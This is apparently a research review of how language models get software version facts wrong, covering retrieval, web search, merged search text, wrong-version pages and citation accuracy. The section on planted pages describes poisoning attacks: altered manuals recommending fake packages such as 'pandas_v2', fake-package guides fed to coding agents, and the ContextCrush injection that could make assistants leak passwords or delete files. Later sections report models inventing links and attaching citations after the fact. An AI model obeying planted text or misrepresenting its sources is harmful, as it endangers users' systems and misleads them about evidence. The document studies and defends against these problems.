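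Selective retrieval can miss changes to a function's parameters. An up-to-date index would catch a function that developers have removed, because its name would be missing. A function with modified parameters keeps its name, so it passes the index check. If the function is common, the model will also give its name a high probability, and the program will not retrieve the page describing the change. The method is therefore most likely to skip documentation for the kind of change that Ashik and colleagues found hardest. CloudAPIBench did not test changes between versions, but the index check had a similar problem when tested on its own. StarCoder2 3B scored 35.96% on rare functions with the index check, compared with 46.07% when retrieving every time, because the model sometimes called a function that existed but was the wrong one, or called the right one incorrectly. An index that also recorded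 when each function last changed could force a lookup for any function changed after the model's training cutoff.

### When the model has learned several versions

Developers often need code for an older version of a library because their other software depends on it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write such code, using 328 problems about 26 Python libraries. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably learned both the required version and others. Current documentation can be wrong for the required version, and the model must also avoid confusing that version with others. One problem required version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a package for drawing charts. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing of a plot with `bw`, which that version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

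Without documentation, the largest commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly solved between 48% and 51% of the problems. Misra and colleagues then gave models the three most relevant pages that a retrieval program found in a collection of 536. GPT-4.1 rose from 48.5% to 58.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 48.8% to 56.1%. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best result, 59.4%, which still left more than 40% of the problems unsolved. However, the program had found only about half of the relevant pages. Some models failed because they lacked the right page and others because they misused it, and the overall scores do not separate the two.

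Live search did not reliably help. The researchers built agents, programs that let a model take several steps and use tools, and gave each agent one of three search tools. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems when it answered directly, but only 23.9% to 33.5% as an agent with search. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same without search (45.1%) as with it (44.1% to 46.5%). The agents also planned their steps and followed different instructions, so the pages GPT-4o found may have had little to do with its lower score. In eight of the nine combinations of model and search tool, the score rose when the agent could also run its code. Reasoning before answering helped less reliably than in the study by Ashik and colleagues, where it raised scores slightly. It lowered the score of OpenAI's o1 from 51.2% to 41.2%, although some other models improved.

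### Results from 2026

Ashik and colleagues needed models with a cutoff before December 2023 to ensure that the models had not learned the changes in training. Their rates therefore describe models that are now several generations old. Newer models may follow the documentation more closely, so their adoption and executable rates could be much higher. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from companies that tested their own software.

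*Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a test at Google with 117 requests for code that uses the Gemini API. An output failed if it used one of Google's old software development kits (SDKs), the packages through which programs call the API. The researchers ran the test with and without a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. This skill described the current models and SDKs, gave sample code and linked to the documentation. Without it, Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.0 Flash passed only 6.8% of the time, so the models' memory of the API was badly out of date. With the skill, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's pass rate rose from 28.2% to 96.6% (Google, 2026). The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less.

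The 96.6% shows that a recent model can almost completely stop using old SDKs when it has short, current instructions. Outputs passed if they avoided those SDKs, so the figure doesn't show that the code worked. It is most comparable to the adoption rate in the study by Ashik and colleagues, which was already 92.87% with documentation, rather than the executable rate of 66.36%. Schmid and McDonald also warn that users have to update the skill themselves, so an old copy could eventually do more harm than good.

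Documentation can also be available without reaching the model's input. In January 2026, Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested coding agents on new functions in Next.js 16. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, agents passed every test when a short index of the documentation was in AGENTS.md, a file that stays in the agent's input throughout. When the documentation was in a skill, which the agent has to open itself, they passed at most 79% of the tests, even with explicit instructions to do so. Without those instructions, they did no better than with no documentation. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* reports that the agents left the skill unused in more than half of the cases. According to Next.js' *Next 16.3 AI improvements*, Next.js now automatically adds a warning to AGENTS.md that the APIs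 "may all differ from your training data" and directs agents to a copy of the documentation inside the project.

*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain for a recent model. It begins with a program that GPT-5.2 wrote for LangChain, a package for building software on top of language models. Three of the program's import statements, the lines that load parts of a package, did not work with the current version because the developers had moved those parts. For example, the program tried to import `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders`, although it was now in `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

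The researchers then built a system that finds official documentation, extracts the import statements and examples, and instructs the model to follow them. It also compares the finished code with the documentation and returns any errors for correction. They tested the system on 300 tasks with LangChain and four similar packages that change often. For GPT-5, it reduced library errors by 38.1% compared with a plain request and increased the share of correct programs by 4%. A program counted as correct if it compiled and met the requirements for using the library, even if it didn't do what the task required.

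About 62% of GPT-5's library errors remained, even though the model had documentation and a second step to check the code against it. Majdoub and colleagues do not distinguish between cases where GPT-5 departed from a correct page and cases where it never received one. Their system found its pages through a web search, so the search may have caused some of the remaining errors.

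## How does the search step itself bring in false version facts?

Web search should replace a model's outdated knowledge with current documentation. For that to work, the model has to run a search, the search tool has to pass on the text intact, and the page has to describe the right version. Any of these can go wrong, and some people plant false pages.

### Answers given without a search

Models with web search don't use it for every question. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined logs of about 14,000 answers from such models in March and April 2025. According to the logs, Google's Gemini models fetched nothing from the web for 34% of their answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o fetched nothing for 24%. Some of these questions probably didn't need a search. The logs may also be incomplete, since Strauss and colleagues think OpenAI's logs listed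 only some of the pages GPT-4o read.

Those models are now old, and newer ones search at very different rates. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. For each model, they then reran the prompts that had led to a search, this time with search turned off. An automated judge scored the factual accuracy of both sets of answers on a scale up to 5.

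| Model | Prompts with a search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on the same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |

Search improved accuracy for three of the four models, but Claude, which searched most often, did slightly worse with it. These scores are rough, because the judge came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time. All four models scored higher on the prompts they answered without searching, which suggests that they mostly skipped the search when they already knew the answer, so a low search count is not necessarily a fault.

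The instructions a company gives its model also affect how often the model searches. OpenAI's o4-mini ran a search on 634 of the prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those written for GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and on only 169 with o4-mini's, so the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

Models sometimes skip the search even when they need it. For *Look It Up* (2025), Kale gave four models 288 questions that they could answer correctly only with current information. GPT-5 mini searched for 87.5% of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 91.0%, GPT-5 for 92.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 93.9%. The models generally recognised strong signs that a question was about something recent. Questions about software, such as "Which parameters does this function take?", often have no such sign, even if the developers changed the parameters last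 month.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compares models' answers, with and without search, to questions outside their knowledge. Without search, models answered 19% to 39% of the questions correctly, partly because they often declined to answer. When GPT-5 mini and Grok searched, they were right 84% to 86% of the time. Claude Haiku and Mistral missed many more of the questions that needed a search.

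A product that searched last month may not search today. MediaPost's *search fills the gaps for ai chat* reports that the share of ChatGPT sessions with search varied from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026, according to Semrush, a marketing data company. A developer who wants to know whether a version fact came from memory therefore has to check the log for that answer.

### When the search tool changes the text

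Search tools often shorten a page before they pass it to the model. In *Conversion problems in AI web search*, Durner describes an error he found while testing his own chat program. He asked "Who is Nils Durner?" and the model Kimi K3 wrongly answered that he held a patent on bootstrapping peer-to-peer networks, a way for computers to find each other and connect directly.

Durner repeated the request and looked at the text the model had received. OpenRouter's search tool had found his profile on ORCID, a site that lists researchers' work. The profile has separate entries for an academic paper on peer-to-peer networks and a withdrawn patent application on document signing. The tool had compressed the two into one block, with the patent application's number directly below the paper's title. A DeepSeek model made the same mistake from this text. OpenAI's Luna did not use the profile and made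 no claim about a patent.

The same kind of merging could attach one version number to another version's change. Suppose a search tool shortens a page that lists two of NumPy's removals, `np.compare_chararrays` in version 2.0.0 and `numpy.chararray` in 2.5.0. It keeps the heading for 2.5.0 but drops the line about `chararray`, and the entry for `compare_chararrays` ends up under the wrong heading:

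| | Version | Removed | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original entry | 2.0.0 | `np.compare_chararrays` | `np.char.compare_chararrays` |
| Original entry | 2.5.0 | `numpy.chararray` | (not needed here) |
| Merged text | 2.5.0 | `np.compare_chararrays` | `np.char.compare_chararrays` |

A model that received the merged text would report the wrong version even if it copied the text exactly. Asking it to check its answer against the text would not reveal the error, because the two agree, so someone would have to open the original page.

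This example is hypothetical, but Durner found a similar error with dates. His program could also read pages through its own browser, which separated the dates of awards from their names, so DeepSeek gave a 2025 award the date of a 2024 one. After Durner replaced the part of the program that converted pages to text, DeepSeek reported the dates correctly. The same error can happen with release notes, because the version number often appears only in a heading far above the change.

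He also tried two other services, Exa and Jina Reader, on his ORCID profile. Exa's full text kept the paper and the patent application apart, and so did Kimi. Exa's short extracts put fragments of both entries side by side, but neither Kimi nor DeepSeek turned them into the false claim, so merged text does not always lead to a wrong answer. Jina Reader also kept the entries apart, yet DeepSeek described the withdrawn application as a patent. A model could make the same mistake with software by reporting an abandoned proposal as a finished change.

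Durner tested only one page with a few models, so his results don't show how often search tools cause such errors. He reports that Anthropic's web_fetch tool also uses a small model, Haiku, to compress pages first. Some companies don't let developers see the text at all. According to *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), Gemini's own search tools do not expose their results, so the researchers had to connect Gemini to OpenAI's search to study how the model used search results. Without access to the results, a developer can see that an answer is wrong but not whether the tool or the model caused the error.

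### Pages about another version

Searches for software documentation are especially likely to return a page about the wrong version. Developers keep old manuals online because many people still use old releases. Each new release adds another copy of the manual, often with the same page titles and nearly the same text. A search for a function's name matches all of them, and the search engine has no information about which version the user has installed. Older copies may also rank well because they have gathered links from other sites for years. If the search tool drops the address or banner that gives the version, an outdated example, such as a call to NumPy's old `np.compare_chararrays`, looks current.

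*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) measured a similar problem with facts about people, companies and medicines. The researchers collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended and asked the models about them with search on. In August 2026 they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March, but Luna answered that Chriss was, citing an old article on PayPal's site. It had searched the site for his name and the word "CEO", received 18 results and opened none of them.

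Accepting only official sources would not have prevented this error, since the article was on PayPal's own site. The search may have contributed to it, because Luna's query contained the outdated answer and pages that mention Chriss as CEO match that query well. Similarly, a developer who asks whether a function "was deprecated in 1.26" may get pages about 1.26 even if the change came in another release.

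Still, search made the answers much more accurate overall. In controlled tests, Walters and colleagues asked seven model configurations whether statements were true, and search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points. Luna had no access to the current facts without search. With its usual search, it correctly answered 93.5% of the plain questions it did not decline. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, and such answers were more often out of date.

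Some official pages describe versions that do not exist yet. NumPy publishes proposals such as *NEP 52* as well as draft release notes, and both can list removals that have not been released yet. Developers can change or drop a proposal before the release. The newest code in a project's public repository can also contain functions that are not in any published version. A model that finds one of these pages may report a planned change as finished and link to an official source for it.

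A page about another version is usually accurate, so a tool that looks for false content will not flag it. True pages can still mislead a model. In *Lazy Grounding*, a study reviewed in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), true but distracting evidence lowered search agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

Some services try to supply documentation for the right version. Context7, from the company Upstash, provides current documentation to coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code. According to its instructions, users should mention the version in their prompt, as in "How do I set up Next.js 14 middleware?", so that the service can find the matching pages. This works only if the developer knows which version the project uses and remembers to include it.

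### Fiction and machine-written pages

Google's summary presented an invented sequel, "Encanto 2", as real, which shows how a model can report fiction as fact. *Google search hallucinates Encanto 2* (Willison, 2024) quotes the fan wiki's explanation that some of its entries "have yet to exist", which the summary left out. The summary also described the film as "scheduled for release" on a date that had already passed.

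Google also linked to an article about fan art and a short news item about the chances of a real sequel. Together the links made the film look better documented than it was. Questions about unreleased software versions carry the same risk. The best-matching pages may be wish lists, predictions or feature requests, and a short extract can make any of these look like an announcement.

A page can also contain an earlier model's mistake. Suppose a model reports a false removal and a blogger publishes the answer. Another model may find and cite the blog post, and its answer may go online as well. Luo and colleagues describe this loop, in which reports written by models become sources for later reports, but they do not measure how often it happens. Two pages with the same wrong version number may therefore have copied it from the same place, so their agreement is weak evidence. The false tutorials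 about OpenCage spread in much the same way, except that people made them.

### Planted pages

An attacker can exploit the same weaknesses by publishing a false page or editing one that search tools already find, such as a forum thread. The model then receives the false text along with genuine documentation and may repeat it in an answer or in code. Some planted pages contain hidden commands for the model, a method called *prompt injection*. Others simply make a false statement, for example that a new package has replaced an old one. A false statement is harder to detect than a hidden command because it looks like ordinary documentation.

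Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on search systems, focusing on *deep research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. In one study, researchers changed about 13 words on a page that these agents often found. The agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. In another study, researchers added a single unreliable website to real search results, and the attack succeeded in up to 90.5% of cases against the most vulnerable system. None of the 34 studies tested a planted page from start to finish on a commercial deep research product.

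Luo and colleagues also ran their own test, in which three models compared invented consumer products. When planted pages simply called a weaker product the best, the models chose it in none of the reports if there were many other pages on the subject and in 6% if there were few. When planted pages introduced an invented measure of quality on which the weaker product did well, those figures rose to 16% and 28%. New software releases and little-known packages also have few pages about them, so a single false page may have more influence there.

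Researchers have also tested planted text in programming documentation. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) altered some pages in a collection of code manuals to recommend packages chosen by an attacker. One package was named `pandas_v2`, which looks like a new version of pandas, a popular Python package for data analysis. GPT-4o recommended it in 38% of the test questions and GPT-4 Turbo in 2%. The rates for the other five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, ranged from 16% to 36%. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

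Ye and colleagues found that the altered pages could work even when they made up only 0.01% of the collection. They also ran standard code checkers on some of the programs and found no significant difference in quality between those written with altered manuals and those written with clean ones, so such checks would give a developer no reason to suspect the documentation. If an altered manual includes an invented package name and an attacker registers that name, installing the package runs the attacker's code.

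A test from March 2026 used newer models and Context Hub, a service that supplies coding agents with API documentation written by volunteers. In LAP's *“Stack Overflow for AI Agents” Sounds Great*, Mickey Shmueli describes altering two guides, for the payment services Plaid and Stripe, so that they required packages that did not exist. He ran Context Hub on his own computer and never published the altered guides. Each of three Claude models then completed 80 runs.

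| Model | Added the fake package to the code | Added it to the project's standing instructions | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 | 71 | 0 |
| Sonnet | 35 | 46 | 38 |
| Opus | 0 | 15 | 39 |

Opus never put the fake package in its code, but in 15 runs it wrote in the project's instruction file that the project needed the package. Agents read this file at the start of later sessions. Sonnet sometimes warned the user about the package but added it anyway.

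The results probably overstate the risk in normal use. Shmueli told the agents to always consult Context Hub and to follow the setup steps in the documentation, which made them more likely to accept the fake package. He also develops LAP, a competing tool, so he has an interest in the result.

Researchers at Noma Labs discovered a related weakness in Context7, called ContextCrush. Context7 let the people who list a library add custom instructions for AI assistants, which it delivered with the documentation. An attacker could use these instructions to make an assistant reveal passwords or delete files. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, lists Context7 up to version 2.1.2 as affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* calls the flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *context7 prompt injection via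 custom ai instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. According to LAP, Upstash released a fix on 23 February 2026.

### Which defences work

Luo and colleagues tested four defences against the invented measure of quality, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They also ran each defence without an attack to see whether it made the agents worse at their normal work.

| Defence | Attacker's product chosen during an attack (%) | Best product chosen without an attack (%) |
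|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Remove pages that contain commands for the model | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Drop searches that stray from the original question | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Tell the agent to cross-check its sources | 8.8 | 86.2 |
| Mark evidence that depends on a single site | 15.0 | 100.0 |

Removing pages that contained commands reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 3.1% to zero in that test, although it used about 69% more tokens. It did nothing against the invented measure, because those pages contained no commands. Dropping unrelated searches also failed, partly because searches for the invented measure looked relevant. *FORGE*, an earlier study, had better results with a similar method, which reduced the share of affected runs from 38.5% to 18.3%, but it tested only ten questions.

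Telling the agents to cross-check sources reduced the attacker's success the most, but often by making them avoid a conclusion. During an attack, they chose the best product in 66.2% of runs with this instruction and 73.1% without it. Marking evidence that came from only one site did not harm normal work, but an attacker could largely defeat it by using a second site. Against two sites, marking lowered the attacker's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, which could be due to chance.

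Ye and colleagues tried a different defence for code manuals. They asked DeepSeek-v3 to look for harmful code or suspicious packages in the retrieved pages, the full prompt and the finished answer. It caught some attacks but missed others at every stage. They also discuss allowing only packages from an approved list, which they think could work but did not test. They warn that this would favour already popular packages.

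Checking an answer against its cited source will not catch a planted page either. Luo and colleagues point out that if a report accurately repeats a false statement from its source, the citation supports it.

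## What does a source link show, and what does it not show?

A link can mislead in simpler ways than leading to a planted page. To help find the fault, a reader can check whether the page exists, whether it is on the topic, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it.

### Four questions about one link

Suppose a model correctly reports that NumPy 2.0.0 removed `np.compare_chararrays` from its main namespace. It could attach any of these links:

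| Link | Does the page exist? | Is it on the topic? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented address on NumPy's site | No | No | No |
| NumPy's installation guide | Yes | No | No |
| Release notes for 2.5.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release notes for 2.0.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program can find the invented address in a second, and a reader can rule out the installation guide at a glance. The release notes for 2.5.0 take more work to check because they are an official page about removals, so the reader has to search them for the exact function name.

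The table has no column for whether the model used the page, because readers cannot tell that from the page. The answer and the link look the same whether the model took the fact from the release notes or remembered it and added the link afterwards.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures describe how well the links in a whole answer support it. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement. Take an answer with four sentences, all of them true:

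| Sentence | Links | Support |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy 2.0.0 removed `np.compare_chararrays` from the main namespace. | Release notes for 2.0.0 | Full |
| The function is still available as `np.char.compare_chararrays`, a name that already existed in 1.19. | Migration guide, manual for 1.19 | Partial from each, full together |
| NumPy 2.5.0 removed `numpy.chararray`. | Release notes for 2.0.0 | None |
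| NumPy 2.5.0 also removed `row_stack`. | None | None |

The links fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the four links help to support their sentence, so precision is 75%. A link that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's links together support all of it and none does so alone. Using both measures exposes a model that raises one at the expense of the other. For example, attaching every page on NumPy's site to every sentence could raise a model's recall but would sharply lower its precision.

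Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined both measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an early audit of search engines that write their own answers. They put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023, and 34 people judged the results. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%, almost the same as in the NumPy example.

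The averages combine very different results. According to *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, YouChat's recall was 11.1%, while the other three systems ranged from 58.7% to 68.7%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, but lower recall than NeevaAI and perplexity.ai. All four systems are now far out of date.

### Invented links and dead links

When a link does not open, the reader cannot tell whether the model made up the address or the page has since disappeared. An invented address suggests that the model wrote the link itself instead of copying it from a search result. A page that has disappeared suggests that the search tool's index is old. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages, to tell the two cases apart in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research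 Agents*.

They first requested each address automatically. If the request failed, they looked for an archived copy from any date. They counted an address with a copy as dead, because it had once been a real page, and one without a copy as invented. They did not treat error 403, "forbidden", as a failure, because many sites return it to block automated visitors. When they opened a sample of 383 such pages in a real browser, only 0.3% were dead.

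The next table gives results for 10 systems on 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025.

| System | Links tested | Failed (%) | Invented (%) | Dead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
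| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Every failed link from the four GPT models was invented. A model that copies addresses from a real search index should sometimes cite a page that has gone offline, so Rao and colleagues suspect that these models did not take their links from search results. They could not inspect the systems to confirm this.

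They also report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other systems. But Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects Gemini's rate. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than most of the ordinary search models did.

Some errors inflate the rates for invented links that Rao and colleagues call lower bounds. A real page counts as invented if it has gone offline and the archive never saved it. Pages about little-known software packages may be especially likely to be missing from the archive.

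In a second test, the researchers gave three models 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Requests failed for 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's web addresses, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. They took these addresses from the companies' records of each search, not from the text of the answers, so the failures may reflect outdated search indexes more than what the models write.

The paper presents urlhealth, a small program that a model can call while it answers to check its links. It reports whether a page is live, dead, probably invented or impossible to classify, and the model can then replace bad links. With urlhealth, the share of failed links on 435 of the expert questions fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more detailed count in the paper is less favourable to GPT-5.1, with 0.6% of its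 links dead and another 1.8% probably invented.

The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because access was blocked. It also depends on the model to act on its results. The smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the model's final links still failed.

urlhealth tests only whether a page exists. A model that replaces an invented link with a working one has not necessarily found a page that supports the claim. If the claim came from memory and is false, the correction makes the answer look better without making it any more accurate.

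Developers have also complained about invented links from models with search. In *Hallucinated URLs with grounding*, a post on Google's developer forum, mjmak describes using Gemini with grounding, Google's name for connecting the model to search, to find companies' latest fundraising. mjmak told Gemini to use only facts it could trace to the addresses it cited, and to return "NOT_FOUND" if there were none. Gemini often gave the right answer but cited only invented sources. mjmak guesses that about 80% of the results had at least one invented address, and another user reports the same problem.

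That is much worse than the rates in the table imply. If Gemini 2.5 Pro invents 4.8% of its links and the errors are independent, an answer with five links has about a 22% chance of containing at least one invented link. The 80% is only a guess from an undated post. The prompt may also have raised the rate, because it asked Gemini to write the addresses into a structured record, and Gemini may have generated them instead of copying them from the search results.

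### Working links that do not support the claim

In long reports, links to pages that don't support the claim are a much bigger problem than broken links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The instructions required every model to cite sources in a set format and do a minimum amount of searching. A program then matched each sentence with its link and downloaded the page. A language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts.

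| Model | Reports with valid citations (%) | Link works (%) | Page on topic (%) | Page supports claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
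| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |

The last three models are open-source and often failed to produce a report with citations. For the other 11, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, about 55% on average. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, but fewer than half of the pages it cited supported the claim.

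All 14 models were told to cite sources, so asking for links is not enough to ensure that the links support the claims. Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11.1 points below GPT-5.2. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search, from 2 to 150 tool calls (single actions such as running a search or opening a page). The table gives the percentage of claims that the cited page supported.

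| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. The researchers think the models became overloaded and mixed up facts from different pages.

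Another explanation is that a model with two tool calls writes a short report with a few easy claims, while a model with 150 calls attempts harder ones. The study doesn't separate these effects. It also doesn't report how many claims each percentage is based on, and some samples may have been small. Claude's scores at 10 calls, for example, could come from as few as 39 citations. A question about one function needs only a few pages, so the scores at low call counts are probably more relevant to most version facts.

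The sample size behind the main results is also unclear. Onweller and colleagues say they used 130 research questions, but all the percentages for reports with valid citations are multiples of one-thirtieth, which fits 30 questions per model but not 130. If each model was given 30 questions, the scores for Pixtral Large come from only five reports.

Several choices in the method probably lowered the support scores. The judge gave a claim zero if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. A score of 55% therefore does not mean that 45% of the claims were false, or even that the judge was sure the pages failed to support them.

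The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a model explains what `compare_chararrays` does, says that NumPy 2.0.0 removed it from the main namespace, and then links to the release notes. The release notes support the removal, but if they don't explain the function, the first sentence fails. Readers often interpret a link at the end of a paragraph the same way, but the model may have added it to support only the last sentence. Liu and colleagues counted a link only for the sentence that contained it.

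The program also checked each page separately. It would reject both links for the second sentence in the NumPy example, because the migration guide and the old manual each support only half of that sentence. Liu and colleagues would have counted both links as correct, so their 74.5% and the 55% here measure different things.

It is harder to tell how reliable the judge was. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand and adjusted it, but they don't report how often it agreed with them afterwards. The judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page when deciding whether the page was on topic. The paper doesn't make clear whether the same limit applied to the support check. If it did, the judge would have missed facts further down the page, and release notes for a major version are often far longer than 5,000 characters.

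*DeepTRACE*, an audit by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, used a different method and found a similar range. It tested public search and deep research products, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate. It also checked each statement against every source the product listed, including sources not cited for that statement. In Perplexity's deep research mode, 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support in any listed source, and in YouChat's the figure was 74.6%. Some products listed many pages they never cited, so a long list of sources did not indicate good support.

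Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also used a language model as judge, but they compared its decisions with those of human raters. On 100 decisions about support, the correlation was 0.62, which they call moderate. An automated judge is therefore good enough to show that poor support is widespread, but not to detect small differences between models reliably. An acceptance check that uses such a judge will have the same weakness.

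### Links added after the answer

Even when a page supports a claim, the model may have written the claim from memory and looked for a matching page afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalization*. It calls a citation *correct* if the page supports the claim, and *faithful* if the model also relied on the page when writing it.

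To detect post-rationalization, researchers had Command R+, a 2024 model designed to cite sources, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase from its answer, usually two to four tokens, into a passage that did not support the answer, and asked again. A model that cites the passages it uses should ignore the added phrase. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, and in 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had not cited before.

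In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and got much lower rates. In one example, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

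For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, this happened with 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the claims in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and with 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. The different model may explain part of the gap from 57%. Wallat and colleagues also counted only cases where the copied phrase appeared in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case.

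They also repeated the test without adding any words, and the model again cited every passage that it already cited for a different statement. Wallat and colleagues had reported a rate of 55% for such passages in the original test, but a high rate there may not show that the added words had any effect.

Another weakness of the test is that a moved citation doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage about Ledger the first time. Moving the citation to the text about the Joker is careless, but once the words "Heath Ledger plays the" follow that text, it does seem to give the answer.

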